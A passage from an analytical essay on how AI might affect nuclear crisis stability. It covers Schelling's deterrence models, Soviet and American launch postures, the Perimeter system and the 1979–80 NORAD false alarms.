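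Both governments would be better off with stricter thresholds, but Schelling saw that they would struggle to agree on them, because an inspector can count radars but can't see how long a commander will wait to be sure. Machine learning makes verification harder still, since a threshold may be a setting that an engineer can change in seconds. Schelling also cautioned that better warning technology can lead both sides to settle on a higher rate of false alarms than before, much as a buyer in the earlier example could use a better detector's whole gain to catch more attacks.

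Schelling's model also implies that a government can gain by making itself less able to surprise its rival, provided the rival can see the change. It may even benefit from improving the rival's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Which uses of AI steady a crisis

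The model gives a rough way to sort applications.

| Use of AI | Effect in the model | Likely effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, moving and imitating one's own missiles | Lowers one's own R | Steadies |
| Keeping communications working after an attack | Lowers one's own R | Steadies |
| Checking warnings faster | Brings q closer to the truth | Steadies, if leaders keep the time saved |
| Tracking the rival's launchers and submarines | Lowers one's own F and raises the rival's R | Unsettles |
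| Planning strikes faster | Lowers one's own F and raises the rival's R | Unsettles |

McDonnell and colleagues give examples of the steadying kind. Software could choose when to move missiles and where to place decoys. If an enemy destroyed some communications satellites, the software could find commercial or allied ones to take over. It could also help a small staff aboard an aircraft do the work of a larger headquarters.

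Schelling argued that weapons that can only destroy cities are reassuring because they give their owner no reason to strike first, whereas accurate weapons aimed at missiles tempt both sides to strike early. He therefore hoped that both superpowers would have plenty of missile submarines, provided nobody could find them.

Strategists worry most about AI being used to find submarines and truck-mounted missiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how drones might watch mobile launchers continuously while software combined their reports with other intelligence, almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, would report passing submarines. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, tried to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than humans.

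An attacker that finds a mobile launcher still has to hit it before it moves away. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrived, although roads would limit where it could go. The attacker would have to follow every launcher at once, send each new position to a weapon in flight and see through the owner's attempts to hide the launchers. Underwater drones are small, have little power and communicate poorly. Horowitz thinks that watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known channels, would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

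An attacker also needs to destroy almost every launcher. If it has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, and the attempts are independent, it has a 35 percent chance of destroying an entire force of ten launchers and about a 0.5 percent chance of destroying an entire force of fifty.

Schelling's missile arithmetic supports the same conclusion. He assumed that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground, and that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. To leave fewer than that, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. If better tracking and guidance raised the chance from 50 to 80 percent, the attacker would need only about 125, 375 and 1,175 missiles. The country with 200 missiles would then be vulnerable to a rival with fewer.

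A government acts on the danger it believes it faces, which may differ from the real one. Analysts can count a rival's launchers in satellite photographs, but McDonnell and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly judge how well its AI works. A state might therefore lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons because it fears tracking software that would fail in a war. The software's owner might also overestimate it and attack.

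### The security dilemma and inadvertent escalation

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in 1978. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if nobody wants a war. Jervis argued that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

AI surveillance does badly on the second count. McDonnell and colleagues say software could reduce risk by spotting unusual vehicle traffic around nuclear sites or a sudden dispersal of forces, since this could give early notice of an attack. But data that show launchers leaving their garages can also help locate them afterward. A rival cannot know whether the software's owner wants warning or targets, and the owner may want both.

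The rival can respond in several ways, some more dangerous than others. It can build more missiles. China is doing so, probably in part because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By Schelling's arithmetic, larger forces on both sides may even make a first strike less tempting. A cheaper response is to launch on warning or to let field commanders fire without further orders. Horowitz considers this a risk if AI speeds up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they can make decisions. Both measures favor the "always" requirement of nuclear command (weapons can always be used when ordered) over the "never" requirement (they are never used by accident or without authorization).

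Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) applied the security dilemma to the kind of war described earlier, in which conventional attacks on targets such as radars also weaken the enemy's nuclear forces. As its losses mount, the enemy may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate. One of Posen's main examples was NATO's plan to fight the Soviet navy in northern waters, where Soviet missile submarines were hiding.

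In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), SIPRI examines how AI outside nuclear forces could add to such dangers. One pathway is decision-support software in conventional headquarters that describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends a course of action. Even a plain description can push a commander towards escalation through what it emphasises, and the commander has little basis for challenging an opaque system. SIPRI also shares Agahi's doubt that software can judge what another government intends. If headquarters also make decisions faster, they have less time to discover a misreading before the other side reacts to it.

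The second pathway is closer to Posen's. AI improves the surveillance, targeting and guidance of conventional weapons that could hit nuclear forces. McDonnell and colleagues note that destroying missile trucks might once have required a nuclear barrage across their whole patrol area, whereas conventional missiles that recognise their targets might be enough. Having a conventional option makes it politically easier to attack nuclear forces, but the victim might still respond with nuclear weapons.

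SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to survive such attacks in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The institute does not estimate how likely either pathway is, and it leaves open whether AI creates new dangers or only adds to old ones.

The war in Ukraine is a partial test. SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, the kind of targets that worried Posen. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine had explicitly added drones to the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, but Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons. One explanation is that its submarines and land-based missiles were never in danger, so R barely changed. A state with one small missile force might have reacted differently.

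### When the danger is what deters

Schelling showed that a higher risk of accidental war can also deter aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor act of aggression is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. It is easier to believe a threat to do something that might lead to war whatever either side wants, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance".

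Schelling's purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel. The owner sets it going and shows the enemy that each day it has a known chance of starting a total war. The owner can't stop it, and it will run until the enemy gives way. At a risk of 1 percent a week, the chance of war reaches about 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year. He added that a more automatic device may be less risky, since the enemy has less reason to hold out and see whether the owner loses his nerve.

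Suppose an aggressor wants territory worth 10 and would lose 1,000 in a general war. Any risk of war above 1 percent should deter it. If the defender's forces create a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 20 and the aggressor doesn't attack. If the defender installs safer software and the risk falls to 0.5 percent, the expected loss is 5 and attacking becomes worthwhile. The defender can't cut the risk below 1 percent and keep the deterrent effect, because the risk is what deters the aggressor.

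However, only some risks deter. In Schelling's account, danger deters because it rises when the other side acts aggressively and falls when that side stops. A warning computer that is equally likely to fail whatever the rival does gives the rival no reason to hold back, so a government can fix it without losing any deterrence. The trade-off between safety and deterrence arises with dangers that grow in a crisis, such as forces on high alert and thresholds that commanders have loosened.

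Automation can also bind a government to retaliate. The reasoning behind the Soviet Perimeter system was that an attacker gains nothing by killing the leaders if a machine will respond even after they are dead. Such a machine is supposed to act only after an attack, but if its sensors can mistake something else for one, it creates a risk of war before any attack, as Schelling's box does.

For either device to deter, the enemy must know about it and believe that nobody will switch it off. AI is poorly suited to this because governments keep military software secret and can change it without outsiders noticing. Researchers have begun to use surveys to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Decision support binds a government even less, since a person can reject the advice. But a rival who expected a hurried leader to follow it might still see something like the roulette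 wheel.

Surviving such a threat does not show that it was safe. Schelling compared a state that gets through a crisis to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and learns almost nothing about the odds of the next. Likewise, the fact that no false alarm has yet led to a nuclear launch does not show that the risk is low.

### The case that AI makes war less likely

McDonnell and colleagues think AI could save time during an attack, including part of the five to fifteen minutes they allow for carrying out a launch order. It could save more time in a slower crisis. In October 1962, it took at least 36 hours for senior officials to hear that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet forces in Cuba. Software could also warn a government that a routine missile test or reconnaissance flight would cross one of the other side's red lines.

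Horowitz adds that much of the pessimism assumes foolish behaviour. Armed forces want their equipment to work and test it, and leaders dislike limiting their own choices. The Pentagon's difficulty in validating AI for critical systems has slowed adoption. He expects the danger to vary over time, with people trusting a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers may ignore software that has correctly identified a false alarm. He concedes that no empirical evidence yet settles the argument. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, even Peters (2026), who supports military AI, opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions but favours using AI to study how crises escalate.

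Horowitz's point about foolish behaviour is a good answer to predictions that generals will hand early warning over to an untested machine, but a weaker answer to Schelling's argument, which assumes that governments are rational. Each government sets its threshold sensibly, given what the other is doing, and together they create a danger that neither wants. Testing the software more carefully would not remove that danger.

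The two views therefore differ mainly in what they assume about retaliation. If both sides are confident that enough of their weapons would survive, F is close to R, the trigger is high, and leaders can use any minutes that AI saves to check a warning. McDonnell and colleagues think the risk of escalation would stay low if the United States, Russia and China all kept that confidence. If one side loses that confidence, leaders may instead use those minutes to launch sooner.

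Horowitz also treats this confidence as the deciding factor. He suggests that states which trust their ability to retaliate will be slow to take risks with AI, and that vulnerable states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will find automation more tempting. But a state's confidence depends partly on its rivals' programmes. The United States is secure enough to keep AI out of its own launch decisions, but its progress in tracking other countries' missiles gives weaker states a reason to use it in theirs.

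## Alert postures in doctrine and procedure

A false alarm can start a war only if a government is prepared to act on it. That depends on the government's alert posture, which is how quickly it can fire its weapons and how much evidence its leaders require before they order a launch.

Under launch on warning, leaders order retaliation on sensor evidence, before any warhead has exploded. Under ride-out, they absorb the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. Launch under attack falls between the two, but authors disagree about where. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it the same way as launch on warning, as a launch after detection but before the first impact, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington group that publishes declassified records. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, separates the two by the strength of the evidence, with launch under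 attack requiring confirmation from more independent sensors, which takes longer but screens out more false alarms. Soviet planners used the term for a launch after the first nuclear explosions on their territory. A promise to launch only under attack can therefore mean waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning, or waiting until a missile base or a city has been hit.

### How the Soviet Union planned to wait

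Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs Soviet procedure from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers fought over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending ride-out. Planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and partly because Soviet radars stood close to the targets they protected and would detect incoming missiles late.

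In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system raised an alarm, it also graded the threat, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Once the General Staff had validated the alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself order a launch.

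The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The leaders would decide whether to launch only after that. Podvig suggests that they might have left a single missile, or even a single explosion, unanswered because it would probably have been an accident.

The procedure split one decision into two, much as Turner's graded warnings did. Leaders could send the preliminary command on fairly weak evidence because they could still decide not to launch. If Podvig is right, an alarm like the one in September 1983 would normally have led to a preliminary command at most.

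The Soviet Union would have lost most of its force if it had ridden out an attack before retaliating. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s, Moscow began moving from ride-out to its own version of launch under attack. It hardened its missiles so that crews could fire them even after warheads had struck neighbouring silos.

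Other specialists read the record differently. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a leading critic of high alert, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy once the warning system improved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes the whole Soviet command system as built on launch on warning. Podvig's view has also shifted. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) wrote that the main purpose of Russia's warning system was almost certainly to allow launch on warning in a crisis. In the 2025 account he still accepts that such a launch was technically possible, though extremely risky.

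Missile readiness alone does not show whether the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture. During the Carter administration, American intelligence reported that up to 70 percent of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes, and officials took this as a sign of such a posture. But a missile built to fire after surviving a nearby explosion would also need to launch quickly. The National Security Archive cites Podvig's estimate that such a launch would take two and a half to three minutes, including a 90-second pause after the blast.

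### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

If leaders wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, an attack could kill them before they give the order. One Soviet response to this risk was Perimeter, a system of rockets that could transmit a launch order directly to missile silos, bypassing every intermediate headquarters.

The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch. According to Podvig, the post first had to confirm that there had been nuclear explosions and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. How much freedom its officers then had is unknown.

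Two accounts of Perimeter describe a person controlling the launch, although its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests a machine that would launch by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a journalist's interviews, describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Barrett calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which does not rule out a decision by a lower-level officer.

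Soviet planners discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s. Leaders would have switched it on in a period of threat and told the adversary they had done so. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's military industry department, complained in an internal document that the proposal had received too little attention. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated this way. Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that no such mode existed in 1985, but it is weak evidence about later years.

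### What Russia, the United States and China declare

Russian doctrine now openly allows for launch on warning. The 2020 version listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The revised doctrine (Russian Federation, 2024) kept this condition and added reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles. These must also cross the Russian border, which is not required for ballistic missiles.

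The doctrine does not define "reliable data" or state how many sensors must agree. It permits a nuclear response without requiring one, and leaves the decision to the president. It also treats uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence, so the warning clauses may be partly meant to worry an attacker. Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged, because the geography that shaped it is the same.

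The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) describes launch under attack as an option the country keeps but does not depend on. Land-based missiles remain on daily alert. Under the president's guidance, planners must also prioritize reducing any pressure to launch during an attack. A human must stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" appears to extend this rule to warning and decision support, although a person in the loop could still see only what software has selected.

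Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning similarly stated that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond.

The 2024 report reflects the Biden administration's guidance, but the Trump administration began a new nuclear strategy review in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites press reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official in charge, wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, which means destroying as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible. The association, an advocacy group, argues that damage limitation encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can arrive. But Colby also wants more regional nuclear options, which the association opposes. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer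 to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) includes testimony in which Colby confirmed that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options.

The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) judges that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike", a launch before the first enemy warhead explodes. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. For a half-hour flight, that would leave about 26 minutes for radar confirmation, a decision and a launch. China has also likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, and in December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

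This is a rival government's assessment, and the Pentagon qualifies most of it with "probably" or "likely". The satellites, silos and tests are evidence of China's capabilities, but they don't show what its leaders would order. Beijing still pledges never to use nuclear weapons first. An early-warning counterstrike is compatible with that pledge if the warning is true, but after a false warning China would be using nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating.

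### The case for prompt launch

Missiles in fixed silos are easy to find, and an accurate enough attacker can easily destroy them. If they are launched before the attack arrives, it hits only empty silos. In 1970 Harold Brown, later Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, argued that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make a strike on American silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. Podvig adds that this ability also weakens the temptation to strike first, since even vulnerable missiles can survive an attack this way.

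Critics reply that this only postpones the pressure, because leaders who no longer have to fire before an attack must still decide within minutes of an alarm. The option may also fail when it is most needed. A 1981 Pentagon study considered a case in which attacks on the command system came only three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. It found no combination of equipment and procedures fast enough to get a launch order out.

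In 1975, analysts at RAND, a research institute that advises the US military, recommended developing the ability to launch missiles under attack so that no enemy could count on destroying them on the ground. They opposed announcing this as a policy, and thought saving the missiles was not important enough to justify such a dangerous commitment.

But a rival has to guess what an ambiguous capability means. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at arms talks in 1970, accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American policy might have some deterrent value but thought a mistaken view of that policy would be more dangerous. When Smith asked whether governments should fire on warning signals that might be wrong, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov told an American general that, as a military man, the American should know the answer.

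Vulnerable silos can also look threatening. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, virtually all the officials recalled believing that the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that American silos were close together and relatively poorly protected. Because the missiles were unlikely to survive an attack, they seemed to the Soviet high command to be meant for striking first.

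Supporters of prompt launch also warn against de-alerting, which lengthens the time needed to launch through physical or procedural changes, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. In a crisis, each side might rush to put its forces back on alert, fearing that the other would finish first and attack. Podvig accepts that this race could be more dangerous than the accidents de-alerting is meant to prevent.

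His solution is to de-alert in secret. A missile that cannot fire will not launch by accident, whether or not a rival can inspect it. If both countries kept their forces off alert most of the time but sometimes returned them to alert without notice, an attacker would never know when to strike. But secrecy does nothing to reassure the other side, which must assume that every missile is ready and so may keep its own forces on alert.

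Podvig doubts that smaller steps would be enough. He calculated that if Russia and the United States each kept only 500 warheads on alert, and otherwise followed their usual practices, fewer Russian missiles would survive a first strike than in 2005. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) proposed that the two presidents jointly renounce launch on warning and stop rehearsing it. Ending the exercises might weaken the habit of prompt launch, but Podvig objects that a political promise leaves the capability intact, and leaders could break the promise within minutes of a serious alarm.

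### The case against prompt launch

A president who intends to launch on warning has very little time. The table combines two estimates. Podvig estimated in 2006 when satellites and radars would both have detected an attack, and RAND estimated in 1975 that American missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The table applies the seven-minute figure to Russia only as an illustration.

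| Country under attack | Time from confirmation to impact | Time left to assess and decide |
|---|---|---|
| United States, most scenarios | 20–25 minutes | 13–18 minutes |
| Russia, many scenarios | 15–17 minutes | 8–10 minutes |
| Russia, shortest case | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |

In 1961 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, told a senator that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. Yet he reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. Pentagon reviewers under President Carter similarly wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a ...".

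The second objection is that the warning may be unreliable. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false. Ten years later William Odom, a White House military adviser, tried to have launch under attack removed from the war plan because the warning system was "just not good enough". He added that many of the missiles in the plan were aimed at Soviet silos that would already be empty.

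Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had been more optimistic, calling the chance of simultaneous false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". That judgment is reasonable only if the sensors' errors are independent. Barrett also points out that false data can enter the system after the sensors, as happened in 1980 because of a faulty computer chip.

Critics of prompt launch also argue that submarines make it unnecessary, because a country that loses its silos can still retaliate from the sea. This argument is more persuasive for the United States, which keeps most of its survivable warheads on submarines, than for Russia, whose military has long preferred land-based missiles. Supporters can reply that submarines may become easier to track, but a government could then protect its ability to retaliate by hiding its forces better instead of relying on a decision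 made in minutes.

### Would better warning let leaders wait?

The adoption of warning satellites suggests how AI might entrench prompt launch. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, considered "fire on warning" militarily attractive but politically unacceptable, though they expected better warning systems to make it more acceptable. A White House paper the next year opposed the idea as dangerous but noted that a new satellite might give only one false alarm a year. The satellites entered service in the early 1970s. Blair recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, and in October 1979 launch under attack became a formal option in the war plan.

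American planners moved toward prompt launch partly because warning had improved and partly because they feared that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy American silos. Better warning does not always lead to prompt launch. According to Podvig's later account, the Soviet Union built an extensive radar network without coming to depend on it for launch decisions.

AI could weaken the most persuasive objection to launching early, that the alarm may be false. In the earlier detection example, 94 percent of alarms in a crisis were correct at the best setting. A leader who received such an alarm would have little reason to wait for more evidence unless she was confident that her forces and communications would survive an attack. If she was confident, the better information could help her decide to wait, for instance by showing that only one or two missiles were coming.

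In 2006 Podvig judged that the American warning system might produce fewer serious false alarms than the Russian one, but that each American false alarm might be more likely to end in a launch because operators trusted the system. He thought the decay of Russia's system after 1991 had probably been beneficial, because it taught officers to doubt the system. He worried more about a sudden repair than about gradual modernisation, because operators would have no time to learn how far to trust the new equipment. The same concern applies to replacing warning software all at once.

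Podvig was also sceptical of sensors meant to confirm that no launch had taken place, an idea close to Sankaran's, because officers in a crisis might interpret a silent sensor as evidence of tampering. He preferred to remove early warning from launch decisions altogether.

The harm an AI error could do therefore depends on the procedure around it. If leaders plan to launch on warning, an error could contribute directly to a nuclear strike. Under the Soviet procedure, it could lead to a preliminary command, after which leaders would wait for explosions. The command is still risky because it unlocks the system and empowers a reserve post, but a second, very different failure would have to follow before anyone launched. Requiring stronger evidence also guards against the time pressure that the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) predicts AI-enabled warfare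 will create. The association recommends that nuclear states move away from prompt retaliation.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

By contrast, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own dead-hand system to deter nuclear attack, as Schwartz and Horowitz recount. Such a system has the same appeal as Perimeter.

Schwartz and Horowitz consider automated launch "incredibly dangerous". They warn that an aggressor could use it too, for example by invading a neighbour and threatening automatic nuclear strikes if anyone intervened. Automated launch also conflicts with the American policy of keeping a human in the loop.

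Perimeter is a weak precedent for full automation if, as Podvig concludes, Soviet leaders never adopted the automatic mode. A dead hand would also add less to deterrence for the United States than for a country with few survivable forces, because the United States has submarines and airborne command posts that could retaliate after an attack on Washington.

The danger would depend largely on the trigger. A machine that fired on warning would turn any sufficiently convincing false alarm into a nuclear strike. One that waited for explosions and the loss of the leadership would be harder to fool, but a single bomb smuggled into the capital could meet both conditions. A surviving officer could try to find out who had planted it before retaliating, whereas an automatic system would need instructions for that case programmed in advance.

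## The record of false alarms

In every known false alarm, somebody recognised the error before anyone ordered a launch. Some specialists credit individual officers, some credit layered checks, and others think the organisations in charge were luckier than they admitted. Historians can use American documents to follow a few cases minute by minute. The Soviet cases are less certain because, as Podvig warns, Soviet documents on false alarms are virtually non-existent.

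### The American ladder of conferences

Around 1980, when data suggested a possible attack, officers at four American command posts joined a conference call to judge the warning. The posts were NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of these calls.

A missile display conference brought together the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president. No missile attack conference had taken place by October 1980, and Barrett,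 Baum and Hostetler still knew of none when they wrote the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013).

Under SAC's own procedure, its duty officer could send bomber crews to their aircraft at any sign of an attack, without waiting for a conference, because parked bombers had only minutes to escape.

Documents describe five threat assessment conferences between 1978 and 1980. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) records the first, and Hart and Goldwater list the other four.

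| Date | Apparent threat | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | A warning from a radar system in North Dakota | The system's computer had made a mistake |
| 3 October 1979 | A missile from a submarine off Oregon | A radar had picked up a rocket body about to fall from orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Simulated data had entered the live system |
| 15 March 1980 | A Soviet submarine missile that might reach North America | Soviet forces had fired four missiles in training, one on an unusual path |
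| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A computer chip had failed |

The 1978 conference lasted seven minutes. From the beginning, Odom thought an attack was very unlikely because the radar was among the last sensors that would see incoming missiles. The October 1979 alarm was more frightening. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning, and he told his superior he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left. The missiles in the March 1980 case were real, and Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

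Three of the five alarms began in computers rather than sensors. That share is surprisingly large given what NORAD spokesmen told the senators, which was that computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, while sensor readings led to thousands of conferences. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but a plausible explanation is that crews dismissed readings caused by sunlight and test launches every day and had much less practice at dismissing false information from their own computers.

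### Why the published counts differ

Published totals run from six to more than 20,000, mostly because writers count different levels of the ladder.

| Figure | Period | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| 20,784 | 1977–84 | All false indications, including routine ones |
| 1,622 | 1979 | All missile display conferences |
| 2,228 | January–June 1980 | All missile display conferences |
| 78 | 1979 | Display conferences about a possible threat |
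| 69 | January–June 1980 | Display conferences about a possible threat |
| 43 to 255 a year | 1977–83 | Display conferences about a possible threat |
| 6 | 1978–80 | Threat assessment conferences |
| 7 | 1960 to early 1978 | Alarms on which NORAD's commander gave a formal judgement |

The figures for 1979 and 1980 come from Hart and Goldwater. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, rounds them to 1,500–2,000 events a year, fewer than 100 of them potentially threatening. That is right for 1979 but too low for 1980, when there were more than 2,000 conferences in six months. At that pace, the full year would have had about 4,500 conferences, nearly 140 of them about possible threats.

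Barrett and colleagues give a range of 43 to 255 for "missile display conferences", without separating routine ones. The range must leave out routine conferences, because the total for 1979 was 1,622, of which only 78 were about possible threats. The often-quoted total of 20,784 must include routine conferences, since it averages about 2,600 a year.

The figure of six comes from *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant. Barrett and colleagues report either zero or two threat assessment conferences in each year from 1977 to 1983, so two a year from 1978 to 1980 would make six. The figure of seven comes from *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978), in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, told Carter that NORAD's commander had rated his confidence in the warning as "no" in all seven cases.

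A rising count does not necessarily mean rising danger. Marsh gives three other reasons for the increase: more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were flying in harmless directions. The counts also omit false messages from computers and communications equipment before June 1980, because nobody kept records of them.

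### Test data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The false alarm was unusually convincing. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the missiles appeared to be heading for command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, the targets an enemy would choose in an all-out war. The same attack appeared at several command posts, so it did not look like a local fault.

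The attack that appeared on NORAD's regular warning display was a simulation. Engineers were using it to test NORAD's computers when it somehow reached the display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

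NORAD sent up ten fighters. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president or the defence secretary on board. The alarm ended after officers found that the satellites and radars showed no launches.

The evidence conflicts on how many people believed the warning. In December, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. But documents that the National Security Archive published later show that eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. The officers who briefed Hart were defending their command to a senator, so NORAD's earlier assessment is probably the better guide to what people thought at the time.

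The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm may combine two incidents. Robert Gates, a White House official who later became defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates, who had heard the story from Brzezinski, blamed exercise tapes, which fits November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account uses that date. However, a count that jumped from hundreds to more than 2,000 in the small hours fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better.

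### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its communication lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a chip in the device that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the others.

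For six seconds on 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles and the screen in Maryland showed 9,000. The command posts took no action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. A longer alarm followed six days later, in the early hours of 3 June. Podvig reconstructed it from Hart and Goldwater's report, a NORAD chronology, and *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), the memo that Defence Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter on 7 June. Times are Eastern.

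| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later | |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported "all clear" because no sensor had detected a launch |
| 2:29 | SAC: clear | SAC told crews to stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
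| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | Pentagon: soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles, all shown as having already landed | The Pentagon called a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD judged the information false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported that there was no attack |
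| 2:57 | | The conference ended, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

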